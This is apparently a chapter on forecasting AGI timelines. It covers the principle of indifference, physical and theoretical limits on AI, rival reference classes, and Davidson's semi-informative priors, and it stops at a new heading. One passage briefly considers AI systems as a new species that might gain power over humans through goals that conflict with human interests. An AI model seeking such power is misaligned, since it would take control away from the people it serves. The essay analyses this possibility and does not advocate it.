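*University of Pittsburgh's HPS 0628 Paradox* uses colours to show that giving each possibility an equal chance can produce contradictory results. If we know nothing about an object's colour, it is either red or not, so the chance of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, but the three chances can't add up to 3/2. Applied to AGI, this reasoning gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2036 if the options are "by 2036" and "not by 2036", but 25% if they are "by 2036", "from 2037 to 2056", "later" and "never".

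Dividing the possibilities as finely as they will go avoids this for a die, whose six faces can't be divided further, but not for a quantity that varies continuously, because we also have to choose which quantity to divide. *Failed Counterexamples To The Principle Of Indifference*, which defends the principle, discusses a factory that makes square tiles with sides of 1 to 3 inches. If we spread probability evenly over the possible lengths, the chance that a tile's side is under 2 inches is 1/2. But the areas run from 1 to 9 square inches, and a tile with a 2-inch side has an area of 4, so spreading probability evenly over the areas makes the chance 3/8.

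With AI, the choice of quantity can matter far more. Suppose we know only that training the first AGI will take somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, and that developers will reach 10³⁰ by 2036. If we treat every exponent from 26 to 36 as equally likely, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by then. If we treat every number of operations as equally likely, the chance is about one in a million, because nearly all the numbers in the range are close to the top of it. (The range is made up, but the problem would be much the same with a real one.)

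Most people would prefer the exponents here, probably with good reason, since we often have no idea of the scale of an unknown quantity. But that preference draws on experience with other quantities, so it doesn't come from ignorance alone. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel examines the best-known puzzle of this kind and finds exactly two strategies for solving it, one of which is to show that the problem is well posed. Showing this for AGI would require an argument for one way of dividing up the possibilities, much as a forecaster has to argue for one reference class over another.

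### The brain as an existence proof

The existence of human brains is better evidence that human-level AI is possible than the lack of a known limit is. *Conscious Entities' Why no AGI? (2015)* gives the argument that if the brain does it, it seems natural that a machine must be able to do it as well. Donahoe had no comparable evidence for polywater.

Brains show that some physical system can think at a human level, but not that a digital computer can. Deutsch argues that one can, using the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object in as much detail as we like. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he adds that the computer must have enough time and memory. This matters because Davidson's definition of AGI requires it to cost no more than a human, and a computer that took a century and a city's electricity to emulate one minute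 of thought would not meet it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, they argue, emulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could ever measure. They are probably right about the measurement. But AI developers aren't trying to copy a particular brain particle by particle, any more than aircraft designers copy a particular bird, and brains evolved without any such measurement.

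Evolution also took billions of years, so the brain's existence doesn't show that people can find a suitable design quickly. Deutsch argues that the missing knowledge may be quite small. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, he says, so the information for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But those differences modify a working ape brain, which engineers don't have as a starting point.

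Birds showed for thousands of years that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody could have worked out when the first aeroplane would fly by watching them. Similarly, the human brain greatly raises the probability that AGI is possible, but it isn't evidence of when AGI might be built. It also doesn't show that anything can think much better than a human, which many fears about AI assume.

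### How much computing physics allows

Physics does set some limits on computers. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. A computer with the same power supply could therefore erase at most

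20 ÷ (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

We can roughly estimate how much computing the brain does from its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. It has something like 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them. If each passes on one signal a second, that is up to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 100 arithmetic operations for each signal gives 10¹⁷ operations a second, and allowing 1,000 erased bits for each operation gives 10²⁰ erased bits a second, which is still 70 times below the limit.

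Nobody knows how many operations a signal counts as, and someone who thinks the chemistry inside nerve cells contributes substantially to the brain's computation would choose a much larger number. But Landauer's limit applies to the brain too, so on 20 watts it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, whatever its cells are doing.

So the Landauer limit allows a computer to do as much as the brain on the same power. A data centre doesn't need to be that efficient, since one that draws 20 megawatts has a limit on computation a million times higher than the brain's. The calculation removes one possible obstacle to AGI, but it doesn't help with writing the program, because the limit is the same for software that proves theorems and software that prints random digits.

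### Proposed proofs that AI can't match people

Mathematicians and philosophers have also looked for limits on what any program can do or learn. The best-known argument, from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence? (2025)* summarises the argument, insightful people can see that many such systems are consistent, which the systems themselves can't prove. Lucas and Penrose concluded that human insight goes beyond any program.

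*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis (2025)* calls the argument contentious, and there are good reasons to doubt it. People are often wrong about consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic before Russell told him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. A program can also prove that one system is consistent by working in a stronger one, as mathematicians often do. To outdo every program, a person would have to recognise the consistency of systems far too complicated for anyone to understand. In any case, AGI in Davidson's sense only has to match people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and very few jobs involve certifying formal systems.

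A more recent argument concerns learning. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They make the job as easy as they can. She has perfect data on what people do in different situations, and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her program only has to choose a behaviour that a human might show slightly more often than chance would:

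P(program's behaviour is human-like) ≥ (number of human-like behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + a small margin

If two out of ten possible behaviours are human-like in some situation, chance is 20%, and she needs a little more than that.

The proof connects this to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given examples from an unknown source and promised that either a short, fast program predicts the source perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing. The solver has to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved the puzzle intractable, meaning that the work grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance, so no such method can exist. Van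 Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. To solve the puzzle, the learning method must handle examples from almost any source, including ones that work like secret codes, but Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always follow the rules of chess. If we replaced "human behaviour" with "photographs" throughout the proof, it would show that computers can't learn to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they learned to do this years ago. It would also show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

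This objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI infeasible. One could try to repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a secret code, perhaps because people can follow any procedure they are given. Guerzhoy doubts this, since people have limited memories and mostly use procedures that are already written down.

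Even a repaired proof would be hard to use in a forecast, because results of this type describe how fast the required computation grows as problems get larger, not how much is needed at any particular size. The theorem is also about imitating people, which Davidson's definition doesn't require. The best chess programs, for example, beat every human player while playing quite unlike people.

Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, which means roughly that the average over many cases can differ from what happens in one case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. They argue that a machine that learns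 from past data has no guarantee of doing well when the world changes, and that the human world is always changing.

This is true, but treating the lack of a guarantee as proof of failure is an argument from ignorance. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system and that it copes with new situations without preparation. The brain, too, has only past experience to learn from, so they need to explain what it does with that experience that no computer could do.

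They also predict that AI systems will fail on material absent from their training data, and they distrust the test scores that suggest otherwise. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the test in February 2026, after checking 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that several companies' models had seen some of the answers in training. Seeing the answers would have raised the scores, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which would have lowered them.

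Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove their case, and that language models are very effective at programming if people review the output carefully. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a fairer test of their prediction, because no training data contains the answers. AI systems solved some in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that confines machines to what they have already seen, though it doesn't show that AGI is possible.

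### Limits of data, power and money

A technology that physics permits may still be decades away because it costs too much. Suppose an AI system could do any office job but used 1,000 kilowatts while it worked. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $100 an hour. It would be physically possible but too expensive to replace most office workers, so it wouldn't be AGI by Davidson's definition. If engineers made it ten times as efficient, the cost would fall to $10 an hour and it might qualify.

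Shortages of data, electricity and money are parochial obstacles in Deutsch's sense. Developers might run out of useful text to train on, wait years for a power station, or lose their investors. A forecaster can measure these shortages, unlike an undiscovered law of learning, so a search for them is much more likely to succeed. They also affect the date directly, because if the next training run needs more electricity than the grid can supply before 2030, it will have to wait or use less.

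Such a shortage may not be permanent, because people can find substitutes when something becomes scarce. Forecasts should still account for it, even if no law of physics is involved. A forecast for 2036 covers only ten years, so a ten-year delay matters as much to it as an impossibility would.

### Four questions to ask about a missing limit

When someone argues from the lack of a known limit, a forecaster can ask:

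1. **Has anyone looked?** For AI, yes. Physicists have studied the limits of computing since at least the 1960s, and several people have tried to prove that machines can't match human thought.
2. **Would they have found it?** Probably, if the limit followed from known physics. If it concerned what machines can learn, quite possibly not.
3. **Is there positive evidence that the outcome is possible?** The brain is strong evidence for human-level intelligence in some physical form, and weaker evidence for a cheap digital version.
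4. **Is there evidence of a rate?** Neither the brain nor the Landauer limit provides any. It has to come from the history of other technologies or from measurements of AI itself.

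## Choosing among rival reference classes

No physical theory gives a yearly rate for AGI, so a forecaster may estimate one from the history of other things. People disagree about which things to count. Those who compare AI with something earlier often call the result the outside view, and rely on the credibility that experiments and building projects gave that method. Whether their forecasts deserve that credibility depends on what those experiments and projects tested.

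### How the outside view earned its reputation

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making, a story he and Dan Lovallo tell in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The members' guesses of how long the work would take all fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this when he made his own guess but hadn't used it. The team took eight years, and a reader of the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* notes that the curriculum "never saw daylight".

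Kahneman and Lovallo concluded that people treat each problem as unique and predict from their plans, ignoring how earlier plans turned out. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes experiments with the same result in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They told researchers that they had finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline.

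The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure for public works, called reference class forecasting. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough to give reliable statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new project.
2. Work out how the outcome, such as the cost overrun, varied across the class.
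3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), Flyvbjerg reports that roads cost on average 20.4% more than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and railways 44.7% more. If engineers price a railway at £100 million, the planner should expect to pay about £145 million. To limit the chance of overspending to one in five, the planner would budget for an overrun that four-fifths of past railways did not exceed.

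Even here, the base rate depends on whose data one uses. *RCF guidelines for national road projects*, from the Irish roads agency TII, puts the average cost overrun for rail at 38%. The railway would then cost £138 million instead of £145 million, a difference most planners could accept.

Park tested whether the method works. The British Treasury required it for large projects in 2003, and the average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. American planners, who mostly didn't use it, continued to miss their budgets. This is good evidence that the forecasts improved, but not that the projects got cheaper. If a project priced at £100 million costs £138 million, raising its budget to £131 million cuts the overrun to 5% without reducing the cost. Park also mentions the worry that people spend a generous budget because it is available, which would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

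In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends the outside view for personal planning but says it won't work for "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport". Park's results suggest that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about using it for large projects.

The British planners had records of both the forecast and the final cost for many finished projects. The process was also stable. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years, so past errors were useful for predicting new ones. Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing one more ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from it. AGI is not such a case, because there are no earlier AGIs to observe.

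### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that history contains a usable series all the same. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides the past into eras of roughly steady growth, or growth modes. While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Under industry, world output came to double about every 15 years, which is 60 times as fast again. If the next speed-up is of similar size, the new doubling time will be between

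15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 22 days and 15 years ÷ 60 ≈ 91 days

(Hanson writes "somewhere from a week to a month", which is faster than his own ratios imply.)

He estimates a rough date for the next transition by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. It doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and had already doubled ten times in the industrial era when he wrote, which would make the next transition overdue. Using the 16 doublings of animal brains before humans appeared instead gives a date around 2075. He thinks machine intelligence is the most likely cause, because human labour is the one thing the whole economy is short of, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

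A LessWrong user called taw put the belief in an AI-driven transformation among "beliefs in coming of a new world", which he said had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky replied that if he had to choose, he would put self-improving AI in the same class as the origin of life and the start of human design. Anyone who had predicted before either of those that things would continue as before would have been badly wrong. He calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side answers one class with another and no rule decides between them.

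Yudkowsky's main objection is that the evidence for the outside view doesn't carry over to Hanson's series. Each of the students' essays resembled the ones before it, but animal brains, farming and industry differ greatly from one another and from AI. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept vague conclusions, an approach he calls *The Weak Inside View*. He also disputes what the series should measure. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he argues that farming mattered because settled trade led to debt records, which led to writing. A series that tracked the growth of ideas instead of population and output might have different members and ratios.

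Hanson answered in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and wasn't trying to end the discussion. He sees the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He cares about how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, and he asked Yudkowsky to look at how earlier forecasts based on "intelligence" and "self-improving" had turned out.

Yudkowsky is right that experiments on homework can't show that a series of three or four transitions predicts better than a causal argument. But they also don't show that a causal argument about self-improving AI is reliable, and the prediction that "eventually, some AI will improve itself very fast" is hard to score. Hanson's request for a track record seems fair, and it applies to both of them.

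### What "outside view" covers

Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the authors of the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed dropping the term altogether in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He had heard people use it for all of these:

- counting how often something happened in similar cases
- extending a trend, such as world economic growth
- averaging the results of several methods
- adding a few years to a forecast because one's friends are too excited about AI
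- deferring to experts or markets
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction

One well-known forecasting model appeared on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. He complains that the other methods given that name get undeserved credit from the success of reference class forecasting. Someone who says "on the outside view, AGI is unlikely" may have a data set or may just find the idea weird.

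A LessWrong reviewer liked the essay but disagreed with its main point, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and we don't give those words up. The reviewer finds the distinction useful and would ask people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by the essay's advice.

It helps to say whether a forecast relies on a reference class or an analogy. Kokotajlo reserves "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, all the popular comparisons for AI are analogies, and Park's results don't apply to them.

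### Three comparisons for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because there are separate limits on how fast researchers can invent methods, companies can turn them into products, and people and institutions can then change how they work. They also expect people to remain in control.

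*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) denies that it sorts technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Its thesis is about the chain of causes between a capable AI system and that system's effects on society, so it's partly an inside view. Part of its evidence is that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. But it also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. So a developer could remove at least one barrier to adoption with a product update.

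In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are speed limits on its progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan himself says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

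Current adoption of generative AI can't settle which reference class to use. According to *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, people are taking up the technology in the most normal way imaginable. But someone who expects a new growth mode once machines can replace most labour would also expect fairly normal adoption before then.

The third comparison is with a new intelligent species. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, presents it as the main alternative to his view. The worry is that AI systems might come to decide what happens to us, as humans came to decide what happened to other animals. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison because they see AI as a tool.

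| Class | Past cases | Prediction for AI | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | Electricity, the internet | Large effects over decades, with people in control | When AGI will exist |
| Growth mode | Farming, industry | An economy that doubles in weeks or months | Who controls that economy |
| Intelligent species | Humans | Newcomers gain power over the existing inhabitants | When this happens and how fast the economy grows |

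The disagreement about growth is large. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 5% a year, while one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold.

A forecaster may also use one comparison to predict speed and another to predict harm. Hanson uses growth modes to predict the speed of change, but when he asks whether robots would exterminate people, he looks at groups within human societies. He points out that short people don't conspire to murder tall ones and that wars mostly happen between separate nations, so robots that are well integrated into our economy would probably leave us alone. His robots are computer copies of human brains, and the comparison is much weaker for AI systems that don't copy human minds.

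### Who has to prove what

People sometimes try to skip the choice of class by saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, suggests that when a claim seems too wild, we usually have a class in mind that makes it look unlikely. For example, when someone says their start-up will be the next Google, we think of all the other start-ups.

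He tries several such classes on the claim that this century could be the most important in history. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, a random century has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. But civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and most of its technological progress is recent, so this century may not be a random one.

Past economic growth supports opposite forecasts depending on how far back one looks. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden jump look unlikely. Over all of history, growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends the acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The recent stability makes Karnofsky especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier, but he still gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

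He concludes that none of these starting points puts an overwhelming burden of proof on people who expect transformative AI this century. That seems right, but his conclusion doesn't put the burden on the sceptics either. Deciding who has to prove their case is another way of choosing a reference class, and a forecaster needs reasons for that choice.

### Does the same mechanism operate?

A past case is useful if the causes of its outcome are also present in the new case. Past overruns on rail projects predict future ones because planners are still optimistic and still want funding.

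General-purpose technologies spread slowly because organisations change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment. The same mechanism should delay AI in air traffic control and in hospitals. It is less clear that it would delay an AI company that uses its own systems for research, since the company needs no permission from customers and little from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that obstacles outside the AI system would still limit what it can do in the world, however much its design improves. That may be true of the system's economic effects, but it is less relevant to how capable the system becomes inside the company.

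Growth modes do worse on this criterion. Hanson concedes that we don't know precisely how or why the industrial revolution arose, so nobody can check whether AI shares its cause. The mechanism he proposes for AI, cheap copies of skilled workers, also differs from that of farming, which sped up growth by letting the same land feed more people.

Part of the mechanism in the species comparison may carry over to AI. Humans gained power over other animals largely because they could plan and cooperate better, and AI systems might one day plan better than humans. But humans also wanted the animals' land and meat. People disagree about whether AI systems would have goals that conflict with human interests, and we can't learn the answer from human history.

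### How narrow should the class be?

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn proves in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that narrower classes are better when we know the frequencies exactly. The proof compares policies that give the same probability to cases they don't distinguish. The result holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any way of scoring forecasts under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true beliefs.

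A small example shows why. Suppose that half of past projects were railways and half were roads, and that 80% of the railways and 40% of the roads went over budget. We score each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the result, counting an overrun as 1 and no overrun as 0, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives every project the overall rate of 60% has an average score of

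0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

One who uses 80% for railways and 40% for roads gets

½ × (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) + ½ × (0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.20

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know the 80% and has to estimate it from n past railways. The expected score for the next railway is 0.16 + 0.16 ÷ n, compared with 0.20 for someone who uses the overall 60%. The narrow class gives a better expected score only if n is more than four. With two past railways, the forecaster would do better to pool them with the roads.

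This seems to count against using growth modes, which have two reasonably well-documented speed-ups, and even more against using intelligent species, which have one case. But the break-even point depends on how much the narrow class differs from the broad one. If 95% of railways overran and the overall rate was 40%, even a single past railway would be a better guide than the overall rate. People who compare AI with a new species think the gap between AI and electricity is at least that large. A forecaster who knew the gap was that large could justify using one case, but one case can't establish the size of the gap.

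When statistics for the narrow class are poor, Thorn suggests treating it as one of the many groups we could have drawn from the broad class. On average, those groups have the same frequency as the broad class, so the broad rate is a sensible default. For AI, that would mean starting with the rate for general-purpose technologies until someone gives a good reason to think AI is unusual among them. Many people have argued that it is, so the default doesn't settle which rate to use.

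Preferring the narrower class doesn't help when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. In an example from Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and a dachshund is both. Reichenbach would decline to give a probability that the dachshund lives to twelve, whereas Thorn thinks it reasonable to put the probability between 40% and 60%. AI likewise belongs both to the technologies that people have to adopt and to the possible substitutes for human labour. But Thorn's approach would then give a range from 5% growth a year to 16-fold growth, which is too wide to plan with.

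### Fixing the membership before seeing the outcomes

Thorn gives an example of a rigged reference class, made up of a dachshund called Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. This class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members reached twelve. But that is no evidence of how long Flint will live, because we chose the other members by their age at death.

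Several of the classes in the AI debate have a milder form of this fault. Yudkowsky's class contains only enormous changes, so we can't use it to estimate how often a promising new thing turns out to be enormous. Taw's class has a 0% success rate partly because we don't usually describe people who correctly predicted the effects of steam power as believers in a new world.

Hanson's growth modes also include only cases where growth sped up. He notes that writing, computers and plastics didn't change the growth rate, and he leaves them out. That is fine for asking what a new growth mode would look like. To estimate the chance that AI starts one, we would have to include the technologies that didn't, for example by listing every technology that well-informed people at the time expected to transform the whole economy.

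British planners had less of this problem, because the government fixed the classes and railway promoters couldn't choose their own. According to Park, Flyvbjerg doubted that the method would work well where planners deliberately understated costs to win funding. Kahneman thought it would, provided that independent agencies checked the estimates. Nobody has that role for AI forecasts, and many of the people who choose the classes could gain or lose money or reputation depending on the answer. A forecaster can get some of the benefit of an independent check by writing down the rule for membership first and asking someone else to compile the list.

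### Trying the rule on other technologies

A rule for choosing classes should give sensible answers for technologies other than AI. Hanson's rule is that only something that relieves a shortage across the whole economy can start a new growth mode. To his credit, the rule can exclude technologies. He concludes that advanced nanotechnology would not qualify, because it would mainly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of the US economy.

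He also tests the growth pattern against prehistory in *Testing My Growth Model*. Some archaeologists believed that human behaviour changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which would add a transition missing from his series. He cites newer finds that suggest a gradual change, including stone-tipped spears much older than expected. These finds would support any theory of gradual change, not just his, and he admits that the early data are pretty poor. One reader complained that his prediction of a new mode "within a century or so" is too loose, because most people who read it will die before it can be proved wrong.

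The rule "expect a new technology to spread like earlier ones" does well on technologies since 1800, such as electricity, cars and computers. But someone who had applied it in 1750, using windmills and the printing press, would have missed the industrial revolution. The rule is right nearly every time but fails in the kind of case that people fear or hope AI will be, so we can't use its good overall record to judge whether AI is an exception.

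Nobody can test "treat it as a new species" in the same way, because no earlier technology made plans of its own. Chess programs have played better than any human for decades without gaining power over anyone, but they only play chess. The rule needs a threshold for how general or independent a system must be to count as a new species, and we can't get one from history.

### What the criteria leave undecided

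If we require a class's membership to be fixed in advance, we can't get a probability from taw's or Yudkowsky's classes, and we can use Hanson's only to describe a transition if one happens. Comparing mechanisms favours general-purpose technologies as a guide to how fast hospitals and governments will adopt AI. Neither criterion determines how likely AI is to escape the usual pattern. Sample size favours ordinary technologies, but only if AI isn't too different from them, and testing the rules on past technologies depends on the same assumption. To decide whether AI is too different, we have to look at how it works and what it can do, which is the inside view that the reference class was supposed to replace.

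A forecaster should therefore keep more than one class and give each a weight, without averaging their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". Suppose we give 90% to ordinary growth of 5% a year and 10% to 16-fold growth. The average is an economy that grows to about two and a half times its size in a year, which nobody in the dispute expects.

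## Turning reference classes into a probability of arrival

A forecaster who has weighted several reference classes still has to turn them into a probability. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy shows one way to do this for AGI. Davidson imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns only how much time, labour and computing researchers have put in, and that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson then asks what probability this person should have given, at the start of 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

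By design, the answer to this question does not take into account what AI systems can do, and it uses a record that stops at the end of 2020. It is a prior from 2021, useful here as a worked example but not as a forecast for today.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. It has risen on 100% of those days, but three sunrises would not make us certain of a fourth. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and started by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, his rule of succession gives the next trial a chance of success of

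(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

We would get the same fraction by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

To apply this to AGI, Davidson treats each year as a trial. The 64 years from 1957 to 2020 all failed, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance of 16 more failures is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

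which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives the first year of research a 50% chance of producing AGI and the first ten years a 91% chance. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The early optimism also affects later forecasts, because only failures lower the rule's estimate. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will probably stand for about another month, when we know that most buildings last far longer.

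He also objects that the rule's result depends on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% if a trial is one year, 83% if it is two years, and 99% if it is a month. Nothing about AI research gives us a reason to choose one length over another.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (Davidson, 2021). He pointed out that the founders of AI were very optimistic and had expected a significant advance from a single summer's work. He also showed that the length of a trial makes little difference after a few decades. For AGI by 2036, counting in months instead of years raises the probability only from 19.8% to 20.0%.

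Davidson agreed about the later years, but replied that trial length stops mattering only after the rule would already have strongly predicted AGI. He accepted the founders' optimism as a reason for a fairly high starting probability, but not for 50%. I think the objection about the first year is enough to reject the rule. The objection about trial length shows that something is wrong with the rule, but makes almost no difference to a forecast for 2036.

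### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's idea of repeated trials and lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule had fixed or left open:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort, before any failures. Laplace's rule makes it 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes determines how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses one.
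- The start date determines which failures count.
- The trial definition says what counts as one unit of effort, such as a year.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes. Davidson represents uncertainty about the true chance per trial with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes Laplace's flat one. After n failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

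1 ÷ (N + n/v)

With one virtual success this is 1/(N + n), so the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). When we multiply these fractions for m further trials, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of no success in any of them is

(N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central choice for N is 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance that it arrives.

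With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. This makes the first-trial probability easier to judge, because we can translate it into the date by which someone in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving.

| First-trial probability | Even odds by, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
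|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 2005 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 2955 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 4955 | 0.5% |

Decades of failed attempts to build AGI rule out a high forecast, but they can't justify a very low one, as people sometimes argue they do. With these trials, no first-trial probability gives a forecast above 20%. If the first-trial probability is 1/1000, the chance of success in any 16 years would have been 1.6% before research began, and 64 failures lower it only to 1.5%. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 on this method must have expected from the start that it would take many centuries.

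The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of research then fail. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate drops to 1/600 a year, which Davidson thinks is an overreaction to a fairly unsurprising failure. With ten, it drops only to 1/105, which he thinks is too little. He prefers one virtual success, which gives 1/150, but also takes 0.5 seriously. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of one lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

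Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, another reviewer, helped Davidson connect this input to reference classes. If a new case clearly belongs to one class whose members are all about equally difficult, we can be confident in the starting estimate and use many virtual successes. A car insurer is roughly in this position. AGI is loosely linked to several different classes, so its estimate should change more readily in response to evidence.

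The start date also makes little difference at 1/300. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first have bought as much computing power as he assumes a brain has, and this raises the forecast only to 4.8%. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. When Davidson weights those years by technological progress, everything before 1956 adds up to only 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%. Counting all the years equally would lower it to 0.2%, but an ancient year contained far less technological progress than a modern one.

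### From reference classes to a first-trial probability

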